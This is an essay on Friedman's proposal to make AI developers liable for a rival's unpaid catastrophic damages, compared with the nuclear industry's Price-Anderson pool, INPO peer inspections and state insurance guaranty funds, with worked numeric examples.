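Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. If the law required $534 million of care, a firm with $100 billion would still find it slightly cheaper to be careless. But a firm with a little over $110 billion would comply, even though it could pay barely a third of the loss.

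One remedy is to make firms buy insurance for the whole loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets instead shuts out those that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case.

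Shavell's 1986 article also considers making other parties liable. Their liability reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the firm that causes the harm. A parent company usually meets both conditions. A competitor may have plenty of money, but it has no obvious way to control the firm.

### How Friedman's plan would work

Friedman gives two other reasons for involving competitors. Developers are racing one another, so each fears that spending on safety will let a less careful firm get ahead. Regulators move more slowly than the technology and know less about it than developers do. Friedman would therefore give developers an incentive to police themselves.

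The plan wouldn't change who is liable in the first place. A victim would still have to win a case against the developer, and Friedman accepts that the plan would have little effect if developers rarely lost. If courts decided that a terrorist's crime relieved the developer of liability, its competitors would owe nothing either.

By default, the competitors would pay only once the responsible firm could pay no more, which Friedman calls an exhaustion threshold. But he worries that this could bankrupt a firm that is close to a major safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. The law could instead make the competitors pay once the damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the firm could pay, or let a government agency decide.

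An earlier trigger would weaken the responsible firm's incentive to take care. If its competitors took over after the first $50 billion, the firm with $100 billion would cut its spending on care from $319 million to about $184 million a year, and the chance of catastrophe would double to 0.39 percent. Friedman suggests treating the competitors' payments as a loan, which would restore some of the incentive if the firm survived and earned enough to repay it. Letting an agency decide would also give every developer a reason to convince the agency that it was too important to fail.

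Friedman expects developers to respond by making safety agreements. They might commit to outside audits, or share tools that detect and restrain dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Such tools are hard to profit from because competitors can copy them. Under the plan, a developer would have a reason to give them away, since every competitor that adopted them would become less likely to leave it with a bill. (Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to the law to remove any doubt about such agreements.)

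Developers could also form a mutual, an insurance company owned by the firms it insures. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms have done this even though they compete for clients. A mutual of AI developers could offer basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards, and more cover to those that exceeded them.

### Five developers and a $300 billion loss

Suppose one developer causes a $300 billion loss and can pay only $100 billion. Four rivals cover the other $200 billion, in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

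The responsible developer loses $100 billion with or without the plan, so the plan gives it no more reason to be careful. A safeguard that cuts its yearly chance of catastrophe from 1.0 to 0.6 percent saves it $400 million a year in expected losses either way. The safeguard also prevents another $800 million a year in expected losses, which under the plan would fall on the developer's rivals instead of the potential victims.

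Now suppose that the developer has overlooked the safeguard and its rivals could send in inspectors for $100 million a year. A rival would pay for the inspections by itself only if they were likely enough to get the safeguard installed. The last column of the table shows the minimum probability required.

| Rival | Share | Owes after a catastrophe ($ billion) | Saves if the safeguard is installed ($ million a year) | Chance of success needed |
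|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80 | 320 | 31% |
| B | 30% | 60 | 240 | 42% |
| C | 20% | 40 | 160 | 62.5% |
| D | 10% | 20 | 80 | Wouldn't pay even if certain |

Rival D has the smallest share because the formula rates it as the safest. It therefore has the least reason to monitor anyone, although it may know the most about how to prevent misuse. The four would do better to share the cost of inspections, since as a group they would gain from any inspection with more than a 12.5 percent chance of success. But developers see little of one another's work beyond what is published, and inspectors can't enter a competitor's offices without permission.

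The plan would be more useful for expensive safeguards. The developer will install a safeguard on its own if it costs less than $400 million a year. If it costs $600 million, the developer would need $200 million from its rivals, who would be better off paying than going without the safeguard. But they would be subsidising a competitor, which might put off cheaper safeguards in the hope that they would pay for those too.

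Friedman's formula also seems to measure a firm's size more than its carefulness. If a developer doubled the quality of its filters, its computing power, model size and AI revenue would stay the same, so its share of the unpaid losses wouldn't fall. It could reduce its share by training smaller models or selling less. A formula that included the results of independent safety tests would give developers a better reason to improve, but it would require someone to run those tests.

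Friedman has a good answer to the objection that the plan would encourage recklessness. A firm that can't pay for a catastrophe already leaves part of the cost to its victims. Under the plan, that part would fall on companies that understand the technology and would watch a competitor more closely if they thought it had become reckless. This is an improvement if those companies can do something about the recklessness, but otherwise the plan compensates victims without preventing much harm.

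### When the rivals run out of money

The rivals may not be able to pay their shares. In the next table, rival B is rich and the other three can't meet their obligations. The last column assumes that the law makes any rival that still has money cover whatever the others can't pay.

| Amounts in $ billion | Owes | Can pay | Pays without reallocation | Pays with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
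| Rival A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival B | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Rival C | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rival D | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Victims' unpaid loss | | | 60 | 20 |

With reallocation, one developer's catastrophe bankrupts all five and still leaves the victims $20 billion short. Even without reallocation, the attack bankrupts D, the firm the formula rated safest. D also has less incentive to monitor. Because D can lose only $5 billion, the safeguard saves it $20 million a year instead of $80 million.

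These figures could easily be too optimistic. Much of an AI developer's wealth is the value investors place on its future profits, and a catastrophe might reduce that value by leading governments to shut down similar models everywhere. If the attack halved what each rival could pay, the four would raise only $90 billion, leaving the victims $110 billion short.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, has pointed out that sharing liability increases the largest loss firms can cover by less than a factor of ten. In this example, the pool raises it from $100 billion to $280 billion. Even ten developers with $100 billion each could cover only about 6 percent of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic. If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue.

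Weil's own remedy is to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose one kind of attack causes $1 billion of damage 99 times out of 100, and $1 trillion the other time. A developer with $100 billion could not pay $900 billion of the largest loss. Charging it about $9.1 billion in punitive damages after each smaller attack would make up for this on average, and the developer could afford it. But the remedy does nothing if the first successful attack is the catastrophe.

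Ramakrishnan concludes more broadly that tort liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks in advance. They could act even when the potential damage is more than any group of companies could pay for.

### The nuclear industry's pool

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident would be compensated and to limit the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the act as a model for AI.

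Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the operators of the country's large reactors cover the excess, owing an equal share for each reactor, up to about $158 million. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, this pool covered 95 reactors in July 2025, which made it worth about $15 billion.

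The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a 5 percent surcharge can raise each reactor's payment to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It would have more than six years to pay, because the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year.

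The industry owes nothing beyond the $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further. Kierans and colleagues note that the damage could exceed this cap. The shortfall could be large. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

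Unlike Friedman's plan, the pool charges every reactor the same amount, however safe it is. This gives the safest owner as much reason to monitor as the most careless one. But an owner can't reduce its share by running a safer plant.

The pool has never paid for an accident. The most expensive accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of what private insurance would have covered at the time.

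### Inspectors from other companies' plants

The nuclear power industry started policing itself after the Three Mile Island accident. A similar failure had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a supervisor worked out what was wrong and prevented any damage. According to Devanney, an engineer who writes about the field, nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned.

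The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more analysing data and writing the report. INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget, which its members funded.

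INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Outsiders didn't see the grades, which probably made the companies more willing to admit problems, though INPO told the NRC about anything serious it found.

The grades also affected insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants. It could see the grades at INPO's office, and it charged lower premiums to the sites with the best grades. A member that left INPO would have had to prove it had equally good oversight. None ever left, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the insurance of any member that did.

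Losing that insurance could close a plant. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and NEIL is the only company that provides it. An owner suspended by INPO could therefore lose its insurance and violate the NRC's rule. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

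The same report describes large improvements. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and accidents each fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. This is INPO's own account of its success, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. There were no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison, and over the same period regulators tightened their rules and plant operators gained experience.

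### Why the power companies policed one another

Devanney credits the pool, arguing that after Three Mile Island the companies realised Price-Anderson had made them one another's insurers. He calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks they feared claims as high as a trillion dollars.

The sums make this hard to believe. In 1979, the most an owner could owe the pool was $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. The accident's claims never reached the pool. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, so the companies had a much stronger financial reason to prevent accidents at their own plants than to worry about paying for someone else's. Because the law caps the industry's payments, victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of a trillion-dollar claim.

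Fear of the public and the government explains more. The oil spill commission considered this the main reason for safety improvements in nuclear power and aviation, because neither voters nor governments would tolerate repeated accidents. The reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of nuclear safety after the accident, takes its title from this shared vulnerability. As Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* summarises the argument, industry leaders believed that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all. They would have had that reason to set up INPO even if they had owed one another nothing.

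Regulation matters too, since the NRC could close plants that INPO could only criticise. The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO, an industry body, worked with the NRC, the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. They returned for more inspections and sent increasingly detailed letters, but the owner's response didn't satisfy them. It took an order from the NRC to shut the plant down. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives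 lost their jobs.

Insurance probably helped to keep the system working once it existed. In a presentation on INPO's methods, Ellis, who led it at the time, listed insurance rates among the ways it held members to account, along with grades and industry pressure. But those rates were for insuring a company's own plant, so this is better evidence for Friedman's mutual than for making firms pay one another's debts to victims.

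Nuclear power companies also had less to hide from one another than AI developers do. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so they had little reason to fear losing customers to one another. The Oil & Gas Journal, discussing whether oil companies could copy INPO, warned that they used more varied technology than nuclear companies and would worry about antitrust law and trade secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers and often the same engineers. An inspector on loan from one lab to another could learn a training method worth billions.

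Permanent inspectors who belonged to no lab would reduce that risk, though they might fall behind the technology. INPO attracted experts by matching the industry's salaries, which would be expensive in AI. An AI inspection body should also stay out of politics. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, but the American Petroleum Institute was the oil industry's chief lobbyist, and the oil spill commission found that this made it a poor source of safety standards.

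Large developers could also use inspections to keep small ones out of the market. Devanney complains that the big power companies control INPO and don't welcome new competitors, and that INPO has become bureaucratic because plants can't choose another inspector. He proposes that competing inspectors report to insurers instead. For AI, an insurer with its own money at risk might judge a start-up more fairly than the start-up's largest competitors would.

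A law that only made developers liable for one another would leave out the part of the nuclear system that gave INPO its power. If a reckless developer refused to join an AI mutual, the members would still have to pay its unpaid damages. The members would have a real threat against such a developer if the law made membership, or equally strict insurance, a condition of training frontier models.

### What happened to insurers with guaranty funds

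Friedman's own model, the state guaranty fund, has a less encouraging record. States set up most of these funds around 1970, partly to prevent a federal scheme (Bohn and Hall, 1999, *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*). When an insurer fails, the fund pays its customers' claims and charges the state's other insurers for whatever the failed insurer's assets don't cover.

If this made insurers take more risks, the change should have appeared after each state adopted its fund, which happened at various times between 1969 and 1982. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, examined the investments of property and liability insurers for such a change. In the 1996 version by Mayers, Lee and Smith, insurers' investments became riskier after adoption, but the increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders.

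This pattern makes sense because shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, while the fund pays much of the loss if it fails. A mutual has no separate shareholders who could gain at its customers' expense. The result is mildly encouraging for an AI mutual, but its members would be developers whose own shareholders could still profit from risky releases.

Bohn and Hall studied a different gamble. An insurer that is nearly bankrupt and needs cash might sell $100 million of policies too cheaply, even though it expects to pay $130 million in claims years later. Customers would normally avoid such a company, but they buy the cheapest policy because the fund will pay their claims if the insurer fails. The insurer has in effect borrowed from its customers, and other insurers will cover what it can't repay.

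More than a third of failed insurers had increased their premium income by over 50 percent in the two years before they failed, according to NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997). The growth was strongest in types of insurance where claims arrive late. Bohn and Hall acknowledge that this isn't a formal test of whether guaranty funds caused the growth. Fast growth can also ruin an insurer that didn't intend to take excessive risks.

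Lee and Smith, in *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds and Insurer Vulnerability to Misfortune*, found another possible sign of risk-taking. After a state adopted a fund, insurers reported lower losses relative to their premiums, most clearly on policies for businesses. The payments insurers owed the funds were too small to explain the drop. Insurers may instead have been understating future claims, which would make them look financially stronger than they were.

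This kind of recklessness should be less of a problem for AI catastrophes. Insurance customers can leave a weak insurer, so a fund that protects them removes a useful check. The victims of an AI-assisted attack usually haven't chosen the developer, but deployers have. A deployer that is jointly liable with its developer has a good reason to avoid one that can't pay its share. If the developer's rivals would pay that share instead, the deployer can choose the cheapest model, just as a protected insurance customer can choose the cheapest policy.

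The funds also don't seem to have turned insurers into effective monitors. State insurance departments are still responsible for spotting companies in trouble, and the funds act only after a company fails. In most states an insurer pays at most 2 percent of its yearly premiums into the fund, and it can often recover part of that through higher prices or lower taxes. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums would owe at most $20 million. If it recovered three-quarters of that, it would lose only $5 million, which is too little to justify spending much on monitoring.

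Insurers pay into the funds according to how much insurance they sell, with no adjustment for risk. Friedman's plan would improve on this if its formula measured risk, and its payments would be far larger. But larger payments wouldn't give a developer access to a competitor's accounts or safety tests. Bohn and Hall (1997) found less of this gambling where state regulators had more resources. A developer close to bankruptcy would be especially tempted to release a dangerous model early, and a regulator with inspection powers could step in before rivals knew the developer was in trouble.
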